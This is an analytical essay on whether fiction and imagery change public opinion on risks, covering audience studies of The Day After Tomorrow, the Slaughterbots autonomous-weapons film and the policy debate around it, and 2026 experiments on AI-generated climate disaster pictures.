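Both European audiences still favoured action. Asked to choose the film's main message, 82% of the Germans picked the answer about saving the climate and 10% picked the answer that nothing could be done. The more popular answer was worded as a rallying cry, which must have attracted some people to it, but the Germans were also more optimistic after the film that humanity could hold back climate change. In Norwich, fewer than 5% saw no point in doing anything. These results suggest that a disaster film doesn't make its audience fatalistic, at least on the evening they see it.

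The findings from the three countries differ mainly on likelihood, and the researchers' methods explain much of the difference. Leiserowitz compared different people, while the European teams compared the same people before and after the film. The researchers also asked different questions. Americans could report that warming would bring fiercer weather, which the film depicted, while Germans had to judge "climate change" as a whole, with no date given.

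Starting points also mattered. Nine in ten of the German film-goers already thought climate change probable, so their answers had more room to fall than to rise. *Climate Policy for the 21st Century* contrasts the German parliament, which unanimously backed the Kyoto Protocol on cutting emissions, with the United States, where there was no consensus that binding cuts were necessary. The film may have introduced some Americans to a danger that Germans had been hearing about for years.

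### Who buys a ticket

People who choose to see a film about climate change differ from people who don't, and this self-selection can look like an effect of the film. In the survey, 83% of viewers and 72% of non-viewers were concerned about warming, and Leiserowitz puts the American audience at 10% of the population. At those rates, a group of 1,000 Americans would include 83 concerned people among its 100 viewers and 648 among its 900 non-viewers. If the film changed nobody's mind, then 83 of the 731 concerned people (11.4%) and 17 of the 269 unconcerned people (6.3%) chose to see it. Self-selection could therefore explain the whole gap if concerned people were only 1.8 times as likely to go.

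After Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, film-goers still differed from people who had not seen the film. The adjustment reduces the problem of self-selection but does not remove it. Of two Democrats of the same age, the one who cares more about the climate may be more likely to go. A Big Think commentary on the study cites *The Passion of the Christ*, which drew people who were already religious, and *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which drew few Republicans. Such films mostly reinforced what their audiences already believed.

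In the United States, people who had seen The Day After Tomorrow were more likely than others to think that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause a new ice age. Self-selection is unlikely to explain this result, because concern about the climate in general doesn't lead people to expect an ice age. They probably got the idea from the film or the publicity around it.

The European teams avoided the problem by asking each person twice, but their results apply only to people willing to buy a ticket and fill in a form. In Norwich these people were a fairly ordinary cinema crowd, of whom 74% came because they had liked the trailer and only 5% because of an interest in climate or the environment. In Germany 36% gave the climate as a reason for coming. The interviewers there also said they worked for a climate institute, whereas those in Norwich named only their university to avoid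 prompting people.

Neither team had a control group, which Reusswig and his co-authors acknowledge and blame on a shortage of time and money. A control group answering the same questions before and after some other film would have shown how much people's answers change without seeing *The Day After Tomorrow*. Self-selection is less of a worry for *The Day After*, because more than half of American adults watched it, and Schofield and Pavelchak had answers from both viewers and non-viewers from before the broadcast.

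### What the errors taught

Reusswig and colleagues checked the claims in The Day After Tomorrow one by one. They accepted that climate change is real and that humans contribute to it, and they considered a shutdown of the Atlantic current contested but possible. They judged a new ice age, the tsunami-like storm surge and the sudden temperature drops of 150 degrees Fahrenheit very improbable or simply false.

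Some viewers learned both a real mechanism and a false consequence from the film. In Norwich, 83% could name fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic as the cause of the film's disaster, which is a real scientific idea. When the German viewers wrote down something they had learned, 19% mentioned ocean currents and 15% mentioned the false consequence, the cold or the ice age.

The errors may also have damaged belief in the part that was true. Climate change was already under way in 2004, so a German viewer who went from thinking it "very probable" to "rather probable" became less accurate. Reusswig's team suggests, as speculation, that viewers arrived expecting slow warming in distant places, saw New York freeze within days, and were less sure that climate change of that kind would happen. Only about one in ten dismissed the film as fantasy, while about eight in ten thought it was exaggerated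 but basically sound.

A more innocent explanation is that people may have taken "climate change" to mean gradual warming on the first questionnaire and a sudden ice age on the second. They could then have given a lower answer without doubting gradual warming. A question about a specific event, such as a two-degree rise by a given year, would have separated the two explanations, so researchers testing an AI film could also ask about specific events.

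People in the Norwich discussion groups had trouble telling fact from fiction in the film. One complained of not knowing where "the truth ended and Hollywood started" and said that this weakened the film's effect. Several thought they would have trusted the same story more from the BBC. Climate scientists could have marked each scene as true, doubtful or false, but experts would disagree about how to mark the scenes in a film about an AI takeover.

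### A month later

Lowe and his colleagues suspected that some viewers had expressed good intentions in the cinema foyer out of politeness, and invited people back after four weeks. Only eleven took part, one of whom had started to recycle more. Others said that their concern had faded once they were back in their daily lives, and some had wanted to act but didn't know how, because the film ended without suggesting anything they could do.

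The German team reached 101 of its film-goers by telephone about a month later. Of the 99 who answered the question about the probability of climate change all three times, 48 chose the top answer before the film, 30 straight afterwards and 33 on the telephone. The number who thought climate change rather improbable rose from 4 to 7 to 11. The sample is small and its members volunteered, but as a group they were still less confident that climate change was probable a month after the film than before it.

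Public curiosity was also brief. Leiserowitz's essay describes a study he did with Philip Solomon Hart of traffic to six global warming websites. Interest was higher than usual from ten days before the film's release until nineteen days after it, and some organisations missed the first week of this interest because they launched their sites on the release date. Leiserowitz also planned a third national survey at four months, but the essay gives no results from it.

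*An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary, is one of the few films whose effect on spending has been measured. According to Skeptical Science, purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which fund emission cuts elsewhere, rose by 50% in areas where cinemas showed the film, but a year later there was little difference. Fiction may still have a longer influence through the news. According to figures reproduced by Big Think, *The Day After Tomorrow* brought global warming far more press coverage than a major report by the UN's climate panel had, so the film reached even people who never saw it.

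### Hiroshima and the missing precedent

Some campaigners doubt that an AI film could repeat even the success of *The Day After*. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people engage with dangers they can connect to their own experience. In 1983 schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people remembered cities burning in the Second World War. People have no such memories of an AI takeover, only films like *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, which make the idea familiar but also make it look like entertainment.

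Americans had also seen what a nuclear bomb does to a house like theirs. In 1953 the government built a mock neighbourhood in the Nevada desert, filled it with dummies posed as families and blew it up on national television, according to On the Media's *The Day After, Today*. The film's makers could therefore draw on images and evidence from real events, and on government studies of blast and radiation.

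However, the argument assumes that *The Day After* changed opinion and policy, and the polls and the record of Reagan's decisions do not support that. According to Schofield and Pavelchak, the film did change how people felt and what they intended to do. Precedent may explain people's fear before the film better than it explains the film's effect. In a poll from late 1981, three-quarters of Americans already expected a nuclear war within a few years.

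*The Day After Tomorrow* is a useful test because nobody alive remembers an ice age, just as nobody remembers an AI catastrophe. The film still made the British audience more worried, so a film can arouse concern without a precedent. But it did not make the audiences in Norwich or Germany think climate change more likely, and I expect the lack of a precedent for AI catastrophe to matter most when people judge how likely it is.

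In 1983 the two sides disagreed about how to prevent a nuclear war, and some officials disagreed about how many people would survive one, but nobody disputed that the missiles existed or that they could destroy Kansas City. So Shultz could go on television minutes after the film and accept its picture of the danger while defending the opposite policy. The makers of a film about an AI takeover cannot count on such agreement about the danger, because many critics reject the takeover mechanism.

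## Slaughterbots, the 2017 film against autonomous weapons

Campaigners released *Slaughterbots* in November 2017 to win support for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. The film lasts just under eight minutes and opens like a recording of a product launch. The head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, shows a live audience a palm-sized drone with face-recognition software and a small explosive charge. After a few tricks, the drone flies at a mannequin and blasts open its skull. The presenter says nuclear weapons are now obsolete and a $25 million order of these drones could kill half a city.

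Fictional news reports then show that other people have got hold of the drones. Unknown attackers use them to kill members of Congress, and then students who had shared certain political posts online. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, describes the scene in which thousands of drones enter lecture halls at British universities and hunt down these students.

At the end of the film, Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, appears as himself for about forty seconds. He tells viewers that the film is more than speculation, because it shows what would happen if someone combined and miniaturised technologies that already exist. Whether his explanation is enough to make the staged news reports honest is a separate question.

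### Why Russell wanted a film

Russell had the idea for the film because he thought campaigners were failing to explain the danger to the public, the press or officials. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalled meeting a very senior US defence official, who said his experts had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell was worried about scale instead. An army needs ten thousand pilots to fly ten thousand piloted drones, but it can run a copy of the software on every autonomous one. Weapons that need no pilots can therefore become weapons of mass destruction if someone launches enough of them.

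Russell wrote a one-page outline, but the production company's script kept little of it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, paid for the production. The crew filmed armed police in Edinburgh, where they could find empty streets on a Sunday morning. Every drone was computer-generated, including the one in the presenter's hand.

Campaigners screened the film that month at a Geneva meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The film had more than 2 million views by late December. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) puts the total across several platforms at more than 70 million by the end of 2018, and lists coverage by *The Economist*, Fox News, CNN and the BBC.

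### Would governments build them in bulk?

The best-known critic was Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind US policy on autonomy in weapons. He called the film great propaganda and a miserable failure as an argument, in an article that his think tank, CNAS, excerpted as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Scharre accepted that the technology existed but objected to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reproduces: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works against them, that governments cannot keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks. Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, mainly defending the claim that such weapons could be scaled up to cause mass destruction.

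Governments have since produced enormous numbers of small lethal drones, though for a different purpose than in the film. Ukraine's president ordered more than a million a year. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety who argues that the film's weapon is close, attributes 80% of the casualties in the war to drone strikes. But a typical attack drone there carries about a kilogram of explosive, and a human steers it by radio or fibre-optic cable. Software takes over only for the final approach, if at all. Armies keep human pilots because machines cannot yet reliably tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy.

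The film's price now looks more realistic than its plot. Choussat gives about $500 for a basic attack drone and another $500 for a chip that guides it on its last approach. At $1,000 each, $25 million buys 25,000 drones. If three-quarters of them fail to arrive, as happens with some types in the present war, 6,250 get through. If each of those killed one person, the deaths would equal only half of a town of 12,500 people, but more than twice the death toll of the September 11 attacks. This calculation favors the film, because the chip can only follow a target a pilot has already picked and cannot search a building for victims.

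Scharre's doubt about motive has held up so far. Kallenborn, writing for the US Air Force's university, agrees with Russell that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction, since they could kill very many people and could not adequately tell civilians from soldiers. He also thinks they would make a poor deterrent, because an enemy has many ways to stop them and nuclear weapons are more reliable. Choussat replies that a state without nuclear weapons might want them anyway, to threaten one city without the contamination of a biological attack, though no state is known to have tried this.

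### Chicken wire and fibre-optic cable

The presenter in the film boasts that nobody can stop his drones. When Crowder asked whether this was salesmanship, Russell answered that "of course, he would say that", but added that he knew of no effective countermeasure. The US Navy had a laser that could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time, and engineers could shield drones against electromagnetic pulses. Scharre called the idea that there is no defence a farce. He wrote that every weapon has met a countermeasure and that something as simple as chicken wire would stop drones this small. The film shows larger drones blasting holes in walls to let the small ones through, and Scharre's answer was to put further defences behind the first.

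The war in Ukraine supports Scharre more on this point. Nets now cover miles of Ukrainian road, and radio jamming has been the most important defence. The presenter's boast is false for the drones armies use today.

The film may become less false as drones become harder to jam. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot or confuses its satellite navigation. A drone on a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to cut, and one that makes its own decisions doesn't need a link. The Cipher Brief's *The Cat-and-Mouse Game of Preventing Drone Nightmares* quotes an expert who expects drones and defences to keep overtaking each other, with no lasting advantage for either. Soldiers at a front also expect drones and prepare for them, whereas a city at peace would have to put nets and jammers around every school and office before the first attack, and nobody knows how well that would work.

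### What terrorists have done

Scharre held that governments can keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands, but that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. He therefore expected real but limited attacks. By the time of his last contribution to the debate, attackers had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, but not on a scale that would justify the term "mass destruction".

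Armed groups have since obtained military drones, mostly from governments. According to Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots*, Iran supplied Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, and attacks on American and allied targets in the Middle East became almost daily after October 2023. Crude weapons are even easier to get. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* describes how both sides in Ukraine turn ordinary camera drones into bombers with a 3D-printed harness, similar to the kits anglers buy for dropping bait.

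Yet nothing like the lecture-hall attack has happened. The Cipher Brief reported that some experts were baffled that the terrorist drone attack they feared had not come. When the film came out, Peter Lee, who works on politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, had already asked why anyone would go to the trouble of building a micro-drone. He noted that killers in Rwanda murdered 850,000 people in three months, mostly with machetes and garden tools, and that terrorists in Europe were using ordinary vehicles. A reader's comment on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* makes the same objection to Choussat's argument in 2026.

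Lee's point is convincing for indiscriminate killing but less convincing for the film, whose attackers target people for their opinions, which they could not do with a truck. Russell's account better explains why such attacks have not happened. He told Crowder that anyone with only a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, so autonomy becomes worthwhile only for someone with tens of thousands. A terrorist group would need a factory's output, so a government or company would have to make the weapons first.

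### Would a treaty help?

Russell built his case for a treaty on that dependence. Chemical weapons are simple to make and the recipes are public, but nobody has mass-produced them since the Chemical Weapons Convention. Manufacturers have to check who is ordering large quantities of the ingredients. Scharre objected that a ban would not stop terrorists from building crude weapons at home, and might not cover the drones in the film, which pick their targets rather precisely. The two were mostly talking about different attackers, so a treaty could shrink the stockpiles Russell feared without stopping the home-built weapons Scharre described.

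The comparison with chemical weapons has become harder to defend since 2022. Armies could give up poison gas without losing much military advantage, but Ukraine and Russia both depend on drones, whose parts are ordinary consumer electronics. Landmines may be the better precedent, because armies did find them useful. Steve Wright of Leeds Beckett University, who belongs to a group campaigning for robot arms control, argued alongside Lee that the landmine treaty had halved estimated casualties and that even some countries outside it had come to follow it.

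Diplomats have not yet agreed to negotiate a treaty. The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, and under its consensus rule any of the 128 member states can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" on the last night. By 3:30 a.m., the text used "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Experts will now spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding.

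The United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, while Tegmark, speaking for the Future of Life Institute, called it an "empty agreement". Supporters of a ban can still seek a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did with landmines.

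Russell had expected something like this. In a 2017 interview, he put the chance of a ban within ten years at less than 50% and named Russia as the country most likely to obstruct it. Far fewer people will have read these sober forecasts than watched his alarming film.

### What the film changed

*Slaughterbots* got attention. Two years earlier, campaigners had relied on open letters with phrases like "armed quadcopters". The film gave journalists pictures and a name, which was picked from a list of ten or fifteen, probably by someone on the production team. Andrew Yang linked to the film during his 2020 presidential campaign.

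No published controlled study seems to have tested whether the film changed anyone's opinion. A large share of the public already opposed autonomous weapons before its release. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013 and found a majority against them, with nearly 40% strongly opposed. In December 2018, a year after the film, the polling company Ipsos found 61% opposed across 26 countries. Comparing the two surveys can't show the film's effect, because the pollsters asked different questions in different countries and much else happened in between.

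Carpenter's survey also included an experiment, which she reported on the blog Duck of Minerva. Critics had accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of activist groups, of frightening people with its name. Carpenter asked half the sample about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots", and in another question compared dry military wording with "lethal robots". The wording made almost no difference. Campaigners told her that the name had always been meant more to engage the media, which it did seem to do. With 500 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of about six percentage points, so she could have missed a small effect. Two words are also a much weaker stimulus than eight minutes of film. Still, her result shows that a frightening label can win a campaign coverage without making people more opposed than they already were.

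Later experiments found that other information moves opinion a great deal. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander could strike a training camp with a human-piloted drone or with one that chose its own target. Only 7% of those who got no further information preferred the autonomous drone. Telling people that both drones were equally likely to hit civilians by mistake roughly doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous one, which brings the share to about 13%. Telling them that the piloted drone was somewhat more likely to do so multiplied the odds by another ten, bringing the share to around 60%.

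Much of the opposition therefore depends on a belief that machines make more mistakes than people. A separate sample of 300 people guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of misidentifying the target and the piloted one had a 37% risk. The researchers warn that support for a ban could fade if the technology improves.

*Slaughterbots* makes a different argument. Its drones hardly ever miss, and they are frightening because they kill exactly the people their owners chose, so greater accuracy would make them worse. Viewers who absorbed that argument might still oppose autonomous weapons after an improvement in accuracy that would win over the people in the Nigerian scenario. But that scenario concerned soldiers acting under a UN mandate, and viewers might reject murder by drone while still approving of a careful army. A researcher could test this by showing the film to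 half of a sample, giving the other half the same argument in writing, and presenting both groups with the Nigerian choice a few weeks later.

### A catastrophe in parts

*Slaughterbots* extrapolated from components that already existed, so anyone could check the film piece by piece. The table draws mainly on Choussat and Kallenborn.

| Part of the weapon | Evidence | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
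| An aircraft that fits in a hand | A 30-gram reconnaissance drone flies for about half an hour | Exists |
| A lethal charge of a few grams | A Swiss government centre tested a 3-gram charge on a model head in 2018 and judged survival very unlikely | Exists |
| Finding people inside a building | Drones have done this since 2022, usually at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars | Exists, but expensive |
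| Choosing targets without a pilot | Most small attack drones in Ukraine have a pilot until the final approach | Partly |
| Working as a swarm | The US military announced in January 2017 that it had flown 103 unarmed micro-drones together; cooperation in combat is still hard | Partly |
| All of this in one cheap machine | Russell guessed that a crash programme would need less than two years | Nobody has shown one publicly |

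Sceptics and campaigners can both use this list, and it gave the two sides something definite to agree on. In his final reply, excerpted by CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that people who agreed about what was technically feasible still disagreed about how it would play out, which had as much to do with politics and human institutions as with engineering. His four assumptions are all about what governments, defenders and terrorists will do. In his closing speech, Russell vouches for the components but leaves out those assumptions, so a viewer could come away well informed about whether the attack is possible but not about how likely it is.

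With films about an AI takeover, it is harder to check whether the events shown are even possible. They depend most on a superintelligence that pursues its own goals, which does not exist, and experts disagree about whether anyone will build one. The fighting in Ukraine has tested parts of *Slaughterbots* within a decade of its release, but no comparable test could settle a takeover film's central claim before a takeover happened.

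Even a claim that people can check needs a fixed meaning, and the meaning of "slaughterbots" changed between the 2017 film and its sequel. The Future of Life Institute released the sequel, *if human: kill()*, in 2021. Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* (2021) describes its invented news clips of drones and armed robots that kill protesters, help bank robbers and assassinate scientists. The film ends with a more definite remedy than the first, a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people, which the International Committee of the Red Cross had recommended. The institute's press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), answers those who had called the original unrealistic by stating that slaughterbots "have been used on the battlefield". By then the institute used the word for any weapon that identifies,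 selects and kills people without human intervention. In the 2017 film it had meant a swarm of palm-sized drones that recognise faces, and no army had used such a swarm.

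## AI-generated pictures of climate disasters: experiments published in 2026

Researchers seem never to have tested *Slaughterbots* in a controlled experiment, but they have tested AI-generated pictures of climate disasters. Bünzli and Eppler (2026), in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, tested such pictures on 2,580 American adults. The pictures upset people, but the realistic ones did not make them clearly more willing to give anything up for the climate.

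Campaigners were already using AI-generated pictures of climate disasters. WWF UK exhibited generated scenes of ruined nature, and the FloodVision project makes photorealistic views of American coastal towns under water. Bünzli and Eppler wanted to know whether more realistic pictures persuade better, and whether it matters if viewers think AI made them.

### Text, drawings and realistic pictures

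In Study 1, 534 people read a short call for climate action. A random third saw only the text, and another third also saw a simplified drawing of a flooded city, made with ChatGPT. The rest saw the text with a realistic picture of a flooded city, made with the image generator Midjourney to resemble places such as New York or Miami. On seven-point scales, participants then rated, among other things, their fear, sadness, guilt and despair, and their willingness to make personal sacrifices for climate action. Bünzli and Eppler have in mind sacrifices such as higher petrol taxes and more expensive meat.

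Average willingness was 4.2 with text alone, 4.6 with the drawing and 4.5 with the realistic picture. The drawing's lead over text alone was borderline statistically significant, and the realistic picture's was not significant. With about 178 people in each group, chance could easily shift such a difference by a third of a point in either direction. The realistic picture's lead of 0.3 points equals a d of about 0.18, smaller than the average of about 0.3 for fear appeals in health research. Study 1 was too small to rule out either an effect as large as that average or no effect.

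Study 2 repeated the design with 552 people and new pictures, which showed wildfires in California, a hurricane in Louisiana and coastal flooding in Florida. Willingness did not differ significantly between the groups.

Study 3 was the largest, with 1,494 people. Bünzli and Eppler reused the realistic pictures from Study 2 and dropped the drawings. One group read the text alone, another saw the text with a picture, and a third saw the same picture with an AI-origin label stating that it was "created by artificial intelligence". To measure perceived origin, the researchers asked everyone who saw a picture whether they took it for a photograph, thought AI had made it, or were unsure. Of those who saw the picture without a label, 148 people, roughly three in ten, mistook it for a photograph.

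Those 148 people had an average willingness of 4.9, about the same as the 4.8 among people who read only the text. Viewers who suspected AI or were unsure averaged 4.3, and the article's title comes from this low score. The labelled group averaged 4.6, not significantly below the text-only group.

### How a picture can make people push back

Bünzli and Eppler explain their results with the theory of reactance. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, an earlier article from the same team (Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues, 2025), sets out the theory in four steps. People believe they are free to choose, for instance whether to drive to work. A message that presses them to choose differently threatens that freedom. They react by getting angry and arguing back, which is called reactance. Then they try to restore their freedom, perhaps by rejecting the advice, insulting whoever sent it, or driving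 more than before.

Most research on reactance concerns forceful wording, but pictures can also make people feel pressured. Bünzli and colleagues tested pairs of advertisements encouraging Swiss residents to use public transport instead of cars. One pair showed the same person photographed either at eye level or from below, looming over the viewer. Another showed a train in green countryside, either alone or beside crossed-out cars belching smoke. A third showed a man looking either happy or angry. In two experiments, with 240 and 259 people, the looming figure, the crossed-out cars and the angry face all made people feel their freedom was threatened, and all were associated with more reactance and less persuasion.

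Conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every version, but making the pictures pushier did not affect conservatives more than liberals. A gentler picture would therefore help a campaign with both audiences, though conservatives would still feel more threatened than liberals.

A message can provoke reactance and still do no harm overall. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 experiments, with 19,200 participants, that tested messages about the scientific consensus on climate change. They found no evidence that the messages backfired, although some conservatives may have reacted against them. To predict the effect of a disaster picture, a campaigner needs to know how much reactance it provokes and how strong any opposing effects are.

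### Weighing fear against resentment

Bünzli and Eppler fitted a statistical model that estimates how strongly each response is associated with the next. Multiplying the estimates along a chain of responses gives that chain's contribution in approximate points of willingness.

In Study 1, the realistic picture raised harm-related emotion (fear, sadness, guilt and despair) by 1.05 points compared with the text alone. Each extra point of emotion went with 0.43 points more willingness to make sacrifices. Emotion therefore contributed about 0.45 points (1.05 × 0.43) to the picture's effect on willingness.

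The same picture raised the feeling of threatened freedom by 0.83 points. Each point of that feeling was associated with 0.54 points more reactance, and each point of reactance with 0.70 points less willingness. Reactance therefore contributed 0.83 × 0.54 × −0.70, or about −0.31. On these figures, reactance cancels about 70% of the gain from emotion and leaves +0.14, although Bünzli and Eppler write that the two processes offset one another.

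The table uses the same arithmetic for all three experiments, and each sum uses unrounded products. Study 3 adds trust in the sender, which Bünzli and Eppler had not measured before.

| Picture | Through emotion | Through threat and reactance | Through trust | Sum | Measured difference from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, drawing | +0.30 | −0.03 | not measured | +0.27 | +0.4 |
| Study 1, realistic | +0.45 | −0.31 | not measured | +0.14 | +0.3 |
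| Study 2, drawing | +0.14 | −0.14 | not measured | +0.01 | not significant |
| Study 2, realistic | +0.35 | −0.20 | not measured | +0.15 | not significant |
| Study 3, taken for a photograph | +0.34 | −0.12 | no significant change | +0.23 | +0.1 |
| Study 3, AI suspected or unsure | +0.35 | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.5 |
| Study 3, labelled as AI | +0.36 | −0.21 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.2 |

Bünzli and Eppler tentatively suggest that campaigners who use generated disaster pictures should prefer drawings. Study 1 supports this, because the drawing stirred up a good deal of emotion and almost no sense of threat. Study 2 favours realistic pictures on balance, because the drawings aroused much less emotion but still produced two-thirds as much feeling of threat. Together, the two experiments give little reason to expect a realistic picture to beat a drawing, and not much more reason to expect the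 reverse.

These calculations also assume that emotion and reactance cause the changes in willingness. Bünzli and Eppler randomly assigned people to pictures, which lets them conclude that the realistic pictures caused more emotion and a stronger sense of threat, but they did not randomly assign sadness or anger. Someone who already cares about the climate is likely to be both sadder at the sight of a flooded city and more willing to pay a petrol tax, even if the sadness doesn't affect that willingness. Someone who hates petrol taxes may be angry because the message implies one. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and political orientation, and in the first two studies for experience of disasters, which reduces this problem but doesn't solve it.

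### Who suspects a fake?

Viewers who suspected the picture was AI-generated were half a point less willing to make sacrifices than people who saw no picture. However, the experiment did not control who became suspicious, and suspicious viewers may differ from others in other ways.

A hypothetical example shows how far this could mislead. Suppose 30% of people trust campaigners and would score 5.5 whatever they saw, while the other 70% are wary and would score 4.5. A text-only group would average 4.8. Suppose a second group with the same mix sees a picture that has no effect, and the trusting people take it for a photograph while the wary people suspect AI. Those who believed the picture would average 5.5 and those who doubted it 4.5. Compared with the text-only average, the picture would seem to have helped with the first group and backfired with the second.

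In *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn against sorting or dropping participants based on anything the experiment could have influenced. Bünzli and Eppler dropped 34 people from the labelled group who failed to say that the picture was AI-generated. They made up about 7% of the group, so dropping them matters less than the sorting.

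A fairer comparison includes everyone who saw the unlabelled picture. If about 500 people saw it, the 148 who averaged 4.9 and the rest, who averaged 4.3, have a combined average of roughly 4.5, which is 0.3 below the text-only group. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large between groups of this size. Study 3 therefore suggests that the unlabelled picture made people less willing on average, and the invented example cannot explain that effect. It is still unclear whether suspicion was the reason.

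Bünzli and Eppler think suspicious viewers may have felt deceived, as people do when they discover that an article they took for news was paid for. If so, they should have lost more trust in the sender than viewers who had read an honest label. But the loss was almost the same, 0.62 points among suspicious viewers and 0.60 in the labelled group. The two groups also felt about equally sad, frightened and pushed, yet the labelled group was 0.3 points more willing to make sacrifices. As the table shows, the measured responses add up to only −0.06 for the suspicious viewers, about a tenth of the gap they are meant to explain. A simpler explanation for much of the rest is that people who suspected the campaign's pictures were already less willing to make sacrifices.

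The question about the picture's origin may also have affected the results. If participants answered it early, it could have made them doubt the picture in a way that nobody in the first two experiments did. If they answered it late, those who disliked the message may have been more inclined to call its picture fake.

The firmest result in Study 3 is about the label, because the researchers assigned it at random. A realistic picture marked as AI-generated made people feel more pushed and trust the sender less, and did not raise willingness. On the rough average above, though, it did no worse than the same picture without a label. In four studies reported in *Seeing Is Believing?*, however, Verdi, Moeini-Jazani and Schwarz (2025) found that disclosing the use of AI in environmental appeals lowered people's sense of climate risk and sharply reduced their support for the cause, including donations.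 People who read the disclosure doubted that the advertisement was authentic and that the organisation was committed. A campaigner who labels a picture may therefore lose support that one who hides its origin would keep, at least until viewers find out.

### Pictures that no longer look generated

Bünzli and Eppler's realistic pictures had the dramatic lighting typical of AI images at the time, and the researchers say the pictures may not look fully photorealistic today. In *Can You Spot an AI Generated Image?*, Furze (2026) describes Midjourney's usual look as glossy and overly perfect, and says Google's Nano Banana models of late 2025 produce far more believable people. A campaigner working in late 2026 would have better pictures than those in the experiments, at little cost.

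It is hard to say how many viewers would still suspect anything, because success at spotting fakes depends on the subject and the generator. In Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues' *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements in an online game and were right 62% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people averaged 85% on portraits from two older image generators, though those in their sixties averaged only 66%. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reviews an experiment with landscapes, buildings and interiors, which are closer to a picture of a flooded city. People in that experiment detected far fewer fakes when a more advanced model had made them.

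If suspicion really causes the damage, better pictures could help a climate campaign, because more viewers would respond like the 148 who saw a photograph. But they could also make matters worse. In the first two experiments, the more realistic pictures made people feel more pushed than the drawings did, even though no one had raised the question of AI. As people learn that any picture might be generated, they may also begin to doubt real photographs, and Bünzli and Eppler suggest labelling those as well.

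### Real floods, letters from 2050 and generated video

People can photograph floods, so researchers can also test the effect of real pictures. Hart, Feldman and colleagues (2023) did this with news stories in *The Influence of Flooding Imagery and Party Cues on Perceived Threat*. According to Rutgers' *Analyzing Impact of Climate Flooding Images and Political Cues in News Coverage*, 4,408 American adults read an article with a vivid photograph, such as one of a flooded house, with a statistical map of flood risk, or with no picture. The photograph made flooding seem more threatening than the article alone did, while the map made no difference.

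The photograph did not make climate change as a whole seem more threatening, nor did it directly make people more likely to contact a politician or join a protest. Feldman suspects that Americans have more fixed views about climate change than about floods, because the parties have fought over climate change for so long. She also says all the effects were small.

This result is hard to reconcile with any simple claim that pictures persuade better than information. The map of flood risk had no effect on readers, even though it showed how likely a flood is in each place, which they need for a calibrated judgement. A photograph of one wrecked house gives almost no information about likelihood. Perhaps readers could not interpret the map, as Feldman suggests. Campaigners can't conclude that real photographs are safer than generated ones, because Hart and colleagues did not compare the two and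 Bünzli and Eppler did not include a real photograph.

A cheerful picture can weaken a warning. In an experiment Rutgers ran with Yale, people who read a warning about extreme heat beside a cheerful beach scene were less worried than those who read it beside a neutral or negative picture.

Scenes from the viewer's own country may affect viewers more. In *AI-Driven Climate Disaster Simulations and Public Engagement in Agro-Ecological Risk Contexts*, Friman and Elishar (2026) showed 402 people in Israel four short AI-generated films of wildfires and tsunamis, set either in Israel or far away, and told them that AI had made the films. Viewers ranked the Israeli scenes higher on emotion, relevance and willingness to act. But they only ranked the films against one another, as people did with the pictures in O'Neill's workshops, so the experiment cannot show that any film moved people to act.

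#### Letters from a child who has grown up

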